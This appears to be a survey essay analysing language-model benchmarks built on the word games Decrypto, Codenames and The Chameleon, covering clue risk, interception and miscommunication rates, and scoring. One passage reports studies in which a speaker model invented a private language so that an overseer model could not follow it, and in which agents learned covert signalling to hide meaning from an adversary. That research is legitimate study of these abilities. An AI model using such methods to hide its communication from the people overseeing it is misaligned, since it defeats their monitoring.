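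In cross-play, where one player uses GloVe and the other Word2Vec, miscommunications increase with the size of the pool, and most games end in one once the pool exceeds 128 nouns. Lupu and colleagues give the example of a GloVe speaker hinting at "fire" from a pool of 50. The fiftieth most similar noun in GloVe is "oil", which isn't among the thousand most similar in Word2Vec. The partner can still guess correctly if "oil" is closer to "fire" than to any of the other three keywords, but the lower the similarity, the more easily another keyword scores higher.

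The partner's crude method may explain part of the failure. It matches each clue separately, so it can assign two clues to the same digit, which the rules don't allow. The embedding eavesdropper avoids this by considering all three clues together. The method can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lupu and colleagues found the same problem when a language model was the partner.

Lupu and colleagues set the pool at 16 for their other experiments. At that size the two embeddings agree enough to play well together and beat every language model team in the comparison, but they do badly when paired with language models and even worse with people. When Lupu and colleagues replayed ten games using the clues that human speakers had given, each embedding lost all ten through miscommunication, while the original human partners had won four.

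As an eavesdropper in the same ten games, the GloVe player made nine interceptions, almost as many as GPT-4o's ten. This is surprising because it can't interpret the same people's clues as a partner. It probably does better as an eavesdropper because it can detect a recurring theme by comparing a person's new clues with their old ones, without following how the person got from the keyword to each clue. Word-vector teams also play Codenames, where a partner also has to match a clue to words on the table.

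### Why copies of a language model gain nothing from being copies

Language models show no such gap between self-play and cross-play. In Lupu and colleagues' experiments, a speaker did no better with a copy of itself as partner than with a different language model. The number of miscommunications depended mainly on which model was the partner, and the smallest, Llama 3.1-8B, had the most. Lupu and colleagues found this interesting because a model could in principle predict its own copy perfectly. Avsian and Heck looked for a similar effect in single clues and found that listener models did not consistently score their own clues higher or lower than other models' clues.

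Language models learn from overlapping text, so they may associate words in somewhat similar ways, which would help explain the missing gap. But the gap would also be missing if the models gave clues so plain that their differences never mattered. GloVe and Word2Vec have different associations, yet they still play well together with a pool of 16. The speaker's standard prompt also uses plain clues as examples, "cap" for "hat" and "flame" for "fire", which any competent model would understand.

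To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to make the models give more obscure clues. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, did something close to this with pictures. A speaker and a partner saw the same ten images, and the speaker had to describe one so that the partner could pick it out. In one condition, the researchers told the speaker to invent a language that an overseer, another model looking at the same images, would not understand.

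When the speaker didn't share this language, the partner had to invent its own from the same images and rely on the two matching. Pairs of the same model consistently did better than mixed pairs. Two copies of GPT-4o picked the right image up to 71% of the time for flags and 60% for photographs, where guessing would give 10%. That was about 30 percentage points better than the best mixed pairs. Sharing the language helped mixed pairs more, which narrowed the differences. Copies of a model can therefore benefit from their common associations, at least with images, if the task gives them a reason to be obscure.

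Smaller systems can also learn to hide their meaning. In *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, Yu et al. trained a speaker and a listener to refer to things without leaking information to an adversary. The agents succeeded when they had extra training time or shared knowledge that the adversary lacked, and they ended up using fewer messages, each with more meanings. Extra training can help a pair develop common associations, and the shared knowledge serves as a secret.

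The overseer in the picture game was a weaker opponent than Shannon's enemy. It read the descriptions as ordinary language and didn't know that the speaker had invented its own. When the speaker didn't explain its language to the partner, the partner's only advantages were being told about the task and, in matched pairs, being the same model. Another copy of GPT-4o with the partner's instructions would have had both advantages and would probably have picked the right image just as often.

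## Codenames: how much risk a model takes with a clue

In Codenames, the number in a clue is how many words the speaker wants the partner to guess. A clue for several words, such as "Kitchen, 3" on the board described earlier, has to be broader than a clue for one, so it is more likely to also fit a neutral word, one of the opponents' words or the assassin. The last guesses are the riskiest because the partner starts with the best match and moves on to weaker ones.

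A team can lose because the speaker misjudged the partner, or judged the partner correctly but took more or less risk than the scoring justifies. The loss rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

### Recent games and recent training

*MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, that produced the largest recent set of Codenames games. In the final stage, 52 entries played 879 games, and 339 of them (38.6%) ended because a speaker gave an illegal clue, one that directly revealed a word on the board. In the qualifying stage, 85.4% of games ended this way.

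Under the official rules, an illegal clue ends the turn and the opponents get one of their words without having to guess it, but in the competition it lost the game at once. The team In2AI came first overall with Qwen3-8B, a small model it trained by reinforcement learning, ahead of entries that prompted the much larger GPT-5. But that ranking combines Codenames with two other games. In the division for small models, In2AI's entry played 69 games of Codenames. Its own illegal clues ended 4 of them and other players' illegal clues ended 34, so only 31 were played to the end. *MINDGAMES* concludes that its Codenames rankings reflect both strategic skill and the ability to follow rules, so they are weak evidence that the winners predicted their partners well.

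Training can also change how much risk a speaker takes. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on a simplified Codenames with no neutral words and no assassin. They wanted to make the models more creative, and chose the game because its results are easy to check. The speaker gives a clue and names the words it is aiming at, and a fixed partner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, guesses at most as many words as the speaker named. The reward is the fraction of the team's words that the partner finds, minus the fraction of the other words that it picks, and there is a further penalty for guesses that aren't on the board.

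With four words to find and four to avoid, a right guess adds a quarter of a point and a wrong one subtracts a quarter, so an extra guess is worth making if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the full game, a wrong guess ends the turn and may lose the game, so an extra guess would have to be much more likely to be right. A model trained on this reward gets practice at linking words, but it can learn to give clues for more words than would be wise with an assassin on the board.

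### Playing alone, with 25 points for a loss

Stephenson and colleagues measured risk in the most detail, testing models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are well ahead of those, so the older models' scores are more useful for understanding the test than for judging what models can do today.

In the solo version, one team tries to find its nine words in as few turns as possible, and its score is the number of turns it takes. A team that picks the assassin scores 25. Each pairing of models played the same 100 boards.

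The speaker's prompt lists the remaining words by identity and asks for one word and a number. The partner's prompt contains the remaining words and the clue, and asks for the word most associated with it. After each correct pick, the software asks whether the partner wants to keep guessing. If a clue is illegal, the software asks for another one, up to ten times, so rule-breaking has much less effect here than it did in the competition. (The check is crude. It once rejected "education" because CAT was on the board.)

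The researchers also ran a version with two teams, but the prompts they describe give each partner only its own team's clue, so neither team overhears the other. The researchers suggest showing players the other team's clues in future work.

These are the results for teams made of two copies of the same model. The last column is calculated from the published figures, as explained below.

| Model | Average clue number | Games lost | Turns in won games | Mean score | Losses that would match Llama's score |
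|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1.30 | 8% | 8.89 | 10.18 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 16% | 7.83 | 10.58 | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.63 | 14% | 8.00 | 10.38 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.77 | 16% | 7.85 | 10.59 | 14% |
| o1-preview | 1.95 | 13% | 5.93 | 8.41 | 22% |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 2.02 | 22% | 7.06 | 11.01 | 17% |
| o1-mini | 2.09 | 24% | 6.71 | 11.10 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.95 | 25% | 6.65 | 11.24 | 19% |
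| o3-mini | 3.40 | 19% | 6.11 | 9.70 | 22% |

Speakers who gave higher clue numbers generally lost more often. Across all 21 pairings of language models, including mixed ones, Stephenson and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.821 between clue number and losses, where 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical. Four of the speakers appear four times each, with nearly the same clue number every time, so the correlation rests on fewer than 21 independent cases. For the nine teams in the table alone, the correlation is 0.77.

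Whether the extra losses are worth it depends on how many turns the team saves. If a team loses a share p of its games and takes T turns on average in the others, its mean score is

(1 − p) × T + 25 × p

To match a score of M, it can therefore afford to lose

p = (M − T) / (25 − T)

Sonnet wins in 7.06 turns, so it could lose up to 3.12 / 17.94, or about 17%, of its games and still match Llama's 10.18, but it lost 22%. By the same calculation, o1-preview and o3-mini could each lose up to 22%. They lost 13% and 19% respectively, and were the only models to stay within their limits.

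The formula also shows when a bolder clue is worth the risk. Suppose a team expects to finish in eight turns, and a bolder clue would save one turn. The bolder clue improves the expected score only if it adds less than 1/18, or about 5.6 percentage points, to the chance of picking the assassin. This limit is strict because a loss is scored as 25. If a loss were scored as 19, Sonnet and Llama would be about equal.

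The models probably didn't know about this standard. The prompt repeats the official two-team rules, under which picking the assassin loses the game, but it doesn't include the 25 points. Sonnet's results therefore can't show that the model misunderstood the value of caution in the solo game, because nobody had told it how a loss would be scored.

Over 100 games, a loss rate of 22% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so Sonnet's 5-point excess over its limit could easily be luck. The gap between o1-preview's mean score and Llama's is more convincing because it is a little over twice its standard error.

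The wrong words that partners picked also suggest that o1-preview did more than choose its risks well. Not counting the assassin, its partner picked 2.0 wrong words per game, compared with 2.4 for the partner of Llama, the most cautious speaker, and 3.8 for Sonnet's partner. Yet o1-preview asked for about as many words per clue as Sonnet. On one board it gave "Hogwarts, 3", and the partner correctly chose SCHOOL, SPELL and LION. Some of the credit may belong to the partner, though, because o1-preview played both roles. Running it for 100 games cost $288, and the researchers didn't pair it with any other model.

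Some of the other models' clues look more like misjudgements of the partner than deliberate gambles. GPT-4o gave "Picnic, 2" when its team still needed PLATE, TRUNK and BEACH. The partner chose PLATE and then JAM, which belonged to someone else. Even Llama, the most cautious speaker, gave "Spark, 2" when BOLT was the assassin. Stephenson and colleagues often saw speakers choose a clue that fitted one word well and neglect the others it was supposed to cover. Such a clue is dangerous because the partner uses the number to decide how many words to guess, and so keeps going after the only easy one.

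An earlier experiment they describe is also consistent with boldness and skill being different. Several prompting techniques made GPT-4's clues riskier or more cautious, but none significantly improved its results.

A bad clue may mean that the speaker overlooked a good one or that the board allowed no good clue. Researchers could more easily tell which if they could compare each clue with the best one available. But a speaker can use almost any word, and *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) points out that listing every possible clue is impossible in Codenames Duet, a cooperative version of the game.

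### Racing another team

Caution is less useful in a race. An extra turn loses a solo team only one point, but it may lose a racing team the game. If the opponents are certain to finish on their next turn, a safe clue that can't finish the game now is worthless, so the speaker should aim at every remaining word, whatever the risk of hitting the assassin.

Stephenson and colleagues had Sonnet and Llama race each other. Sonnet won 61 of 100 games when it went first and 56 of 100 when it went second. Each result has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the second could be luck. Overall, Sonnet won 58.5% of the 200 games, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is fairly good evidence that it was the stronger team.

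Sonnet won more games than Llama because it was faster, which made up for its extra mistakes. It picked the assassin slightly more often, 35 times to Llama's 30 over the 200 games. In the other 135 games, one team found all its words first, and Sonnet won 87 of those, or 64%.

However, the results for all four models don't follow boldness so neatly. This table leaves out games between copies of the same model, so each model has 600 games:

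| Model | Average clue number, playing alone | Mean score, playing alone | Races won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 10.58 | 56.5% |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 2.02 | 11.01 | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.30 | 10.18 | 47.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.63 | 10.38 | 41.8% |

Stephenson and colleagues say that Sonnet had the best average win rate, but their own results put GPT-4o slightly ahead, even when games between copies of the same model are included. The standard error is about 2 points, so the two are effectively tied. Gemini gave higher clue numbers than GPT-4o and won only 71 of 200 games against it. Llama had the best solo score of the four models but came third in the races, so the format matters, but the results don't show that bolder clues generally win.

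In *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025) made the race more predictable by replacing the second team with a script that normally reveals one of its own eight words each turn and never makes a mistake. To win, a team that goes first has to find nine words in eight turns, so Llama's average of 8.89 turns in the solo version wouldn't be enough. The script doesn't use the clues, so there is no eavesdropper here either.

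Most of the closely examined models lost more often because the script finished first than because the partner picked an assassin. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception. It aimed its clues at more words, and it was the only model whose partner found more than two correct words per turn on average. When the script revealed two words per turn, the partner had to find nine words in four turns, which would be hard for anyone. R1 won 22% of these games, and the other six models won none.

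They also varied the danger directly, using boards with no assassin and boards with five. The seven models won between 50% and 88% of their games without an assassin and between 10% and 38% with five. R1 fell furthest, from 88% to 10%. These figures exclude games the software stopped for formatting errors, and there were only ten boards of each kind, so a single win rate could easily be off by 15 points. A drop was also unavoidable, since five assassins make every clue more dangerous. More tellingly, some speakers kept aiming at many words at once even with five assassins on the board. In one such game, o3-mini aimed at all nine of its team's words and lost.

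In this version the speaker also lists its intended words, which only the researchers see, so they can tell when the partner has misread a clue. For example, o3-mini gave the clue "beyond" for "afterworld", "existentialism" and "imposition", but its partner's first two choices were "extent" and "endlessness", which both belonged to the script. By the end of the game, the partner had revealed half of the script's words, and the team lost after finding seven of its own nine.

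### The partner's share of the risk

The clue number is only a suggestion, because the partner can stop early. Stephenson and colleagues paired Sonnet as speaker with four different partners in the solo version:

| Partner | Turns on which it stopped early | Games lost | Turns in won games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 30% | 6.91 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 6.9% | 22% | 7.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 18.1% | 18% | 7.38 |
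| Llama 3.1 | 21.3% | 21% | 7.67 |

GPT-4o nearly always made as many guesses as Sonnet asked for, and the pair lost 30% of their games. Sonnet lost 18% with Gemini, which often stopped early. The difference is about twice its standard error. Stopping early isn't enough, since Llama stopped most often and still lost 21%. The result depends on whether the partner stops at the right moment and whether its earlier guesses are good.

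A partner can also add risk by taking the extra guess that the rules allow, as o1-preview and o1-mini did on about 15% of their turns. People usually save the extra guess for a word they missed on an earlier turn. In one game, the speaker gave "Wizard, 1", most likely for STAFF. The partner guessed STAFF and then HOOD, which also fits the clue but belonged to the opponents. The speaker would have said 2 if the clue had been meant for both words.

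Mixing models within a team made little difference overall. Among GPT-4o, Gemini, Sonnet and Llama, teams made up of copies of one model lost 15% of their solo games on average, and mixed teams lost 17%. This agrees with the Decrypto results, where language models did no better with a copy of themselves as partner.

As in Decrypto, players built on word vectors depend much more on a matching partner. *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (2024) explains how such speakers typically choose a clue. For each possible clue, the speaker finds the nearest word on the board that isn't its team's, then counts the team's words that are nearer to the clue. A partner with the same vectors guesses the nearest words first, so it can't guess wrong.

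| Speaker and partner | Average clue number | Games lost | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe with GloVe | 1.72 | 0% | 5.24 |
| Word2Vec with Word2Vec | 1.46 | 0% | 6.81 |
| GloVe with Word2Vec | 1.74 | 24% | 12.21 |
| Word2Vec with GloVe | 1.53 | 22% | 12.35 |

Two GloVe players beat every language model team, including o1-preview. With a Word2Vec partner, the GloVe speaker gives almost the same clue numbers but loses nearly a quarter of its games. A clue number measures how many words the speaker asks its partner to guess, and how risky that is depends on the partner.

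The matched teams also show how much a higher number helps when there is no risk. In races between them, neither team ever picked the assassin, and GloVe won 151 of 200 games against Word2Vec.

Their clues can baffle people, such as "Perry, 2" for MEXICO and BERRY. Language models make connections that are easier to follow, but two copies of a model can still share odd ones. In a game from Hakimov and colleagues, a Qwen model gave "wood" as the clue for "attic", "beam", "roof" and "carp". The researchers suspect that it linked "carp" to carpentry. Its copy did pick "carp", which many people would have left for a clue about fish.

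### Speakers that learn about their partner

If the risk of a clue depends on the partner, a speaker should be able to take more risk as it learns how the partner interprets clues. *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (Bills, Archibald and Blaylock, 2025) presents a speaker that does this with word vectors. It starts by assigning equal probability to four possible partners, each using a different set of vectors. After each guess, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the partners likely to have made that guess.

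An example with invented numbers shows how this affects risk. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of partner, one who connects "bank" with rivers and one who connects it with money. The speaker says "bank", and the partner picks STREAM. If the river partner would do that 80% of the time and the money partner 20%, the speaker now has an 80% chance of playing with the river partner. For the next turn, the speaker can give a bold clue, worth 2 points with the river partner and −1 with the money partner, or a safe clue, worth 1 point with either. The partner's guess has raised the bold clue's average value from 0.5 points to 1.4, so the speaker should now choose it over the safe clue.

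The real speaker simulates how each possible partner would respond to each clue. It scores 1 point for one of its own team's words, 0 for a neutral word and −1 for an opponent's word. For the assassin, it subtracts as many points as the team has words. One version of the speaker also adds random noise to the partners' vectors, to allow for partners who don't quite match any of the four.

Bills and colleagues had the speakers play 500 solo games with each partner. These are the average shares of games won:

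| Speaker | Partners using one of the four sets | Partners using other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best speaker that doesn't adapt | 92.6% | 71.8% |
| Adapts, without noise | 96.0% | 76.1% |
| Adapts, with noise | 86.0% | 87.2% |

The first row is a demanding comparison because it uses whichever fixed speaker did best with each partner, which a real player wouldn't know in advance. With unfamiliar partners, the win rate of the speaker that allowed for noise was still 15 percentage points higher. It did worse with familiar partners, probably because it expected some misunderstanding and avoided clues that would have been safe with them.

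Adapting was harder for partners. With unfamiliar speakers, the best partner that used Bayes' rule won 53.4% of its games, compared with 70.6% for the best fixed partners. Bills and colleagues suggest that this is because the partner has to use a clue to infer things about both the board and the speaker. If a clue seems strange, the partner can't easily tell whether the speaker has unusual associations or is aiming at different words. The speaker already has the information about the board, so a surprising guess is better evidence about the partner.

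All of these players used word vectors, and real people differ in less regular ways. For *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet*, Shaikh, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) collected games between people, along with information about the players' backgrounds, personalities and values. Their models predicted how people would play better when they included this information.

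White, Pandey and Pan (2024), in *Communicate to Play*, used the same data, 794 games by 153 players, to simulate partners from different groups. Their example is "boot", which can mean part of a car to a British listener and a shoe to an American. They trained word vectors on the guesses of people with the same level of education, then tested the vectors on other people's guesses. For people with graduate degrees, vectors trained on their own group predicted 60% of guesses, compared with 51% for vectors trained on everyone else. Grouping people by age made no such difference.

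The adaptive speaker has a model of each group and, after each guess, switches to the one that best fits the partner's guesses so far. In simulated games with a partner based on people without a bachelor's degree, a speaker with models of the two more educated groups won more often than speakers with only one of those models. Neither model represented the partner's own group, so the speaker apparently benefited just from being able to choose between two imperfect models.

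The speaker's formula penalizes losing surprisingly little, however. It takes the logarithm of the chance that the partner picks the intended word, then subtracts the chance that the partner picks the most likely game-losing word, along with a smaller deduction for neutral words. Suppose one clue has a 40% chance of finding the word and a 10% chance of losing, while another has a 50% chance of finding it and a 30% chance of losing. Leaving neutral words aside, the first scores −1.02 and the second −0.99, so the second ranks higher even though it is three times as likely to lose the game. Even a speaker with a perfect model of its partner would sometimes take bad risks with this formula.

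## Decrypto: setting up and scoring the interception game

Unlike a Codenames team, a Decrypto team can lose either because a teammate misunderstands a clue or because an eavesdropper understands it, so a test based on the game has to record which happened. Lupu and colleagues built their benchmark so that language models can play all three roles through text prompts, and they published the code.

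### What each player sees

The list of 680 keywords allows about 8.8 billion sets of four, ignoring order, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a particular game before. Evaluators can also supply their own keywords.

Every player first gets the same explanation of the rules, followed by instructions for its own role and a worked example of how to reason. On each turn, a shorter prompt lists the previous turn's code, clues and guesses, all the old clues sorted by digit, the old codes, and the number of miscommunications and interceptions so far. It also gives the keywords, the new code and the new clues, leaving out any that the rules hide from that player.

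In a sample game that Lupu and colleagues reproduce, the keywords are condition (1), task (2), issue (3) and device (4). The first code is 3-1-4, and the clues are "problem", "status" and "machine". The partner guesses it correctly, and the eavesdropper guesses 1-2-3. On the second turn, the clues are "conflict", "tool" and "state". The eavesdropper's prompt now has "status" under 1, nothing under 2, "problem" under 3 and "machine" under 4. A conflict is a kind of problem, a tool is a bit like a machine, and "state" is close to "status", so the eavesdropper has enough to work out the new code, 3-4-1.

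Models have to give their final answer in a fixed format. If the software can't find one, it prompts the model again up to ten times and then fills in a dummy answer, which almost never happens unless the evaluator sets a very low limit on output length. Lupu and colleagues describe no similar check on the clues, and their software lets a language model repeat an old clue.

### Two designs and two kinds of player

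In the first design, one model plays both speaker and partner and another plays the eavesdropper, and then the models swap sides. In the second, the eavesdropper stays fixed while different models play speaker and partner, which tests whether a speaker can work with an unfamiliar partner. The fixed eavesdropper in the main results is Llama 3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

Lupu and colleagues tested six players this way. Four were the language models Llama 3.1-70B, the smaller Llama 3.1-8B, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek-32B below), which learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The other two were the word-vector players, GloVe and Word2Vec. Each line-up played 96 games, 32 with each of three random seeds.

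Six players can fill the three roles in 216 ways, but the two designs need only 72 line-ups. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking cost about 10 cents per role per game, so 96 games with Claude in every role cost about $30. At that price, running all 72 line-ups would cost about $2,000. Because of the expense, GPT-4o was the only closed model in this part of the study.

Lupu and colleagues recommend separating two classes of player, generalists and specialists. Generalists are ordinary models that play without any preparation. Their prompt is part of the test, and nobody may rewrite it to help them. Specialists are players built for the game, such as the word-vector players, a model trained on Decrypto, or a model with a prompt tuned to the rules. A specialist's designer can set a strategy for both teammates in advance, so its score is weak evidence of how an ordinary model copes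 with an unfamiliar task.

Word-vector teams are not directly comparable with language models, because the researchers gave both word-vector teammates the same matching rule and chose the size of the speaker's pool.

### Why win rate is a poor score

In their main results, Lupu and colleagues report the share of games that end in miscommunication, the share that end in interception, and the average number of turns. They found win rate uninformative because language model teams so rarely survived all eight turns. Against GPT-4o, teams made of either Llama model or of GPT-4o itself won none of their games.

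A simple calculation shows how much a win rate can hide. Suppose the partner never makes a mistake, and the eavesdropper never guesses correctly on the first turn but has the same chance of an interception on every later turn:

| Chance of interception per turn | Average game length | Games the team wins |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5 turns | 0.04% |
| 67% | 4.0 turns | 0.7% |
| 50% | 4.9 turns | 6% |
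| 25% | 6.7 turns | 44% |

A speaker that cut the chance from 80% to 67% would be a good deal better but would still average less than one win in 96 games. The improvement would show in the length of its games.

An evaluator can't tell from game length alone why a team lost. If a speaker switches to more obscure clues, interceptions may fall and miscommunications rise enough to leave the length unchanged. The evaluator therefore also needs the interception and miscommunication figures.

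Those figures can also mislead, because a game that ends one way can't also end the other way. Suppose a partner misreads the clues on 10% of turns. It has a 19% chance of making the two mistakes that lose the game over eight turns, but only a 5% chance over four. A strong eavesdropper can therefore make a mediocre partner look reliable by ending games early.

When Lupu and colleagues collected games from people, they let play continue to the eighth turn even after a second interception, to get more clues for later replays. But doing the same with models would also give every partner more turns to make mistakes.

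### Which teams lasted longest

This table shows the average number of turns that each team lasted against each eavesdropper. Both members of a team are the same model.

| Team | Word2Vec | GloVe | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.1-70B | DeepSeek-32B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 4.34 | 4.59 | 7.00 | 6.03 | 5.44 | 4.66 |
| GloVe | 4.45 | 4.25 | 7.28 | 5.38 | 5.30 | 4.92 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.25 | 4.25 | 5.17 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.46 |
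| Llama 3.1-70B | 4.33 | 4.39 | 5.93 | 4.01 | 3.94 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 4.46 | 4.50 | 5.77 | 4.15 | 3.90 | 3.59 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 4.70 | 4.62 | 5.77 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 3.94 |

An eavesdropper that guessed at random on the first turn and correctly on every later turn would win in about three turns. With GPT-4o as the eavesdropper, the language model teams lasted between 3.4 and 3.9 turns, only slightly longer than they would have against that ideal opponent.

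DeepSeek-32B formed the strongest language model team, lasting longer than the other three against every eavesdropper except Llama 3.1-8B. Its lead was never more than about a third of a turn. If games vary as much as in the calculation above, an average over 96 games has a standard error of about 0.12 turns, so most of these leads could individually be luck. The fact that the same team came out ahead five times is stronger evidence that it is better.

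In matches among language models, DeepSeek-32B was the strongest in a team, but GPT-4o was a better eavesdropper than it was against every team in the table. Lupu and colleagues' description of DeepSeek-32B as the strongest model therefore applies only to team play. They also say that larger models generally do better in all roles. This pattern is clear for eavesdroppers, but switching a team from Llama 3.1-8B to the 70B version added at most 0.2 turns, except when Llama 3.1-8B was the eavesdropper.

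The word-vector teams lasted longer than any language model team against all four language model eavesdroppers. Lupu and colleagues write that they did better "across the board", but they had no such advantage against the two word-vector eavesdroppers, where DeepSeek-32B's team outlasted both word-vector teams. A word-vector eavesdropper measures similarity in much the same way as the word-vector speaker choosing the clues, which may be why it guesses their meaning so well. In the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Lupu and colleagues claim only that language models lag behind word-vector players and people "on key game metrics", which fits the results better.

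Scores depend far more on the eavesdropper than on the language model team. Averaged over the four language model teams, games lasted 5.7 turns against Llama 3.1-8B and 3.6 against GPT-4o, so a game length is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also names the eavesdropper.

A team can win with bad clues if the eavesdropper is weak. In one game with Llama 3.1-8B in all three roles, the speaker had given "night" three times for the same keyword by the end of the seventh turn. On the eighth, it gave the clues "desk", "research" and "haunt", all of which were already in the record under the right digits. The eavesdropper correctly matched them to 4, 2 and 1, but then put the digits in numerical order and answered 1-2-4. A correct answer would have been its second interception, but the team won instead.

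Both designs include every team's games against Llama 3.1-70B, so comparing the two sets of results also gives a check on luck. The Word2Vec team lasts an average of 6.03 turns against Llama in one set and 5.56 in the other, a surprisingly large gap given the published standard error of 0.11 for each. For the other five teams, the two averages differ by at most 0.18.

The published standard errors come from comparing three seeds, which is too few to estimate them well. The errors for game length range from 0.01 to 0.33, even though every line-up played the same number of games. An evaluator who wants to rank two similar teams should run more games and calculate the standard error from the individual games.

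### Which partners misunderstand

With Llama 3.1-70B as the fixed eavesdropper, these shares of games ended in miscommunication:

| Speaker | Partner: Llama 3.1-8B | Partner: Llama 3.1-70B | Partner: DeepSeek-32B | Partner: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 12% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 10% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-32B | 25% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

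Most of the variation comes from the partner. Averaged over the four speakers, the share is about 16% with Llama 3.1-8B and at most 3% with any other partner. Larger partners seem to misunderstand less, but the evidence is a comparison of one small model with three bigger ones. DeepSeek-32B misunderstood about as rarely as Llama 3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

The small model made one of its mistakes on the first turn of a game with the keywords mother, cell, fort and device. The code was 4-2-3, and the clues were "machine", "biology" and "castle". The speaker meant "biology" to indicate "cell", but its partner, although a copy of the same model, connected it with "mother" and answered 4-1-3.

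Miscommunication also depends on which model gives the clues. DeepSeek-32B's clues caused the most miscommunication with Llama 3.1-8B and with both word-vector partners. With the word-vector partners, miscommunication ended about 35% of DeepSeek-32B's games, compared with 14% to 29% for the other language models. Its clues were probably less literal, which would also explain why its own team lasted longer.

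These failures can make a poor team look good at keeping secrets. Against GPT-4o, interceptions ended 92% of games for the Llama 3.1-8B team and 100% for the Llama 3.1-70B team. The 8B team lost the remaining 8% because the clue-giver's partner made two mistakes before GPT-4o could make a second interception.

### The worked example in the speaker's prompt

The instructions may encourage obvious clues. In the speaker's worked example, the clue for "hat" is "cap", because it differs from the old clue, "top", but still relates to wearing a hat. The clue for "fire" is "flame", by the same reasoning. The example doesn't discuss how the eavesdropper might interpret either clue.

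Models clearly copy some of this. In a game against GPT-4o, a Llama 3.1-8B speaker needed a clue for "horse" after using "steed", "charger" and "mount". It reasoned, in almost the same words as the example, that the clue should be related to a horse but different from the earlier clues, and chose "beast". For "house", after "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence", it chose "shelter". One more interception would have lost the game, but the speaker's reasoning didn't mention the eavesdropper.

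Copying the wording doesn't prove that the example caused the literal clues. In another game, a Llama 3.1-70B speaker went beyond the example and revised its first ideas to make them less obvious. It replaced "bee" with "nectar" for honey, "nation" with "community" for population, and "toolkit" with "hardware" for equipment. It apparently treated obvious clues as a problem but either couldn't produce clues much further from the keywords or didn't try.

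The rules that every player reads also include a slightly more distant clue, "gentleman" for "hat". The people in the human games read the same prompts, including the worked example, and still won four games out of ten, though people may be better than models at ignoring an unhelpful example.

Lupu and colleagues tested whether the prompts matter. They wrote five versions of each part, which made 625 combinations, and ran 96 games per combination with both Llama models, or 60,000 games per model. Average game length changed little, and model size predicted it better than the prompts did. They conclude that the poor play is more likely due to weak reasoning than to a lack of prompt tuning.

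This evidence is weak for the sample clues. The paper includes only one version of the speaker's instructions and doesn't mention whether any other version removed the example or used more distant clues. If all five versions kept "cap" and "flame", the study couldn't have detected the effect of those clues. It also measured only game length, which can stay the same while one kind of failure replaces the other, and it didn't include GPT-4o or DeepSeek-32B.

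A more direct test would compare three versions of the speaker's instructions, with the rest of the prompt fixed: one with the usual example, one with no example, and one with distant clues such as "magician" for "hat". If the usual example is causing interceptions, there should be fewer without it. Miscommunications would show whether the new clues were still clear enough for the partner. At 2025 prices, each version would cost about 30 dollars to run with a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

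### Newer models and training on the game

Lupu and colleagues first posted their paper in June 2025. The four language models in these matches came out between May 2024 and January 2025, and there appear to be no published Decrypto results for models released in 2026. The scores therefore come from models at least about two years old, and current models may do much better.

Nobody seems to have published results from training a model on Decrypto either. Lupu and colleagues think the game would suit reinforcement learning because games are short and players get frequent feedback. But they wonder whether models trained by playing with copies of themselves would develop peculiar habits, as agents trained from scratch have in other cooperative games. Such a team could score very well in self-play but badly with anyone else, as the word-vector players do.

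The closest existing work is the simplified Codenames training by Deshpande and colleagues, which had no opponent. They reduced the game to a single exchange because longer games take more compute and are more likely to make training unstable. The same shortcut would backfire in Decrypto, because a model trained only on first turns would learn to give the plainest possible clue. Researchers could avoid this by starting each exercise in the middle of a game, with clues from several earlier turns already recorded.

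## The Chameleon: hiding a secret word while proving one knows it

Each player in The Chameleon gives only one clue before the vote, so a speaker has no earlier rounds to worry about. But the clue has to convince the speaker's partners, and the speaker can't tell them apart from the chameleon.

The players who know the secret form a team, and its chance of winning is the product of two probabilities:

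P(team wins) = P(team catches the chameleon) × P(caught chameleon guesses wrong)

Vague clues lower the first probability and plain clues lower the second. Karabag and colleagues calculate how much a team can lose from either kind of clue and compare the results with games between language models.

### Why both extremes lose

The analysis begins with players who ignore what the others have said. For each possible secret, the team agrees on a distribution, meaning a set of possible clues with a probability for each. If the secret is "penguin", a player might say "swims" 40% of the time and "bird" 30% of the time. The chameleon also knows these distributions.

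A strategy is *concealing* if the clue distributions for different secrets are similar, meaning that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two of them is at most some small number α. A strategy is *revealing* if the distributions are far apart, meaning that the L1 distance between any two of them is at least α. The L1 distance adds up the differences in probability over all clues, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no clue in common.

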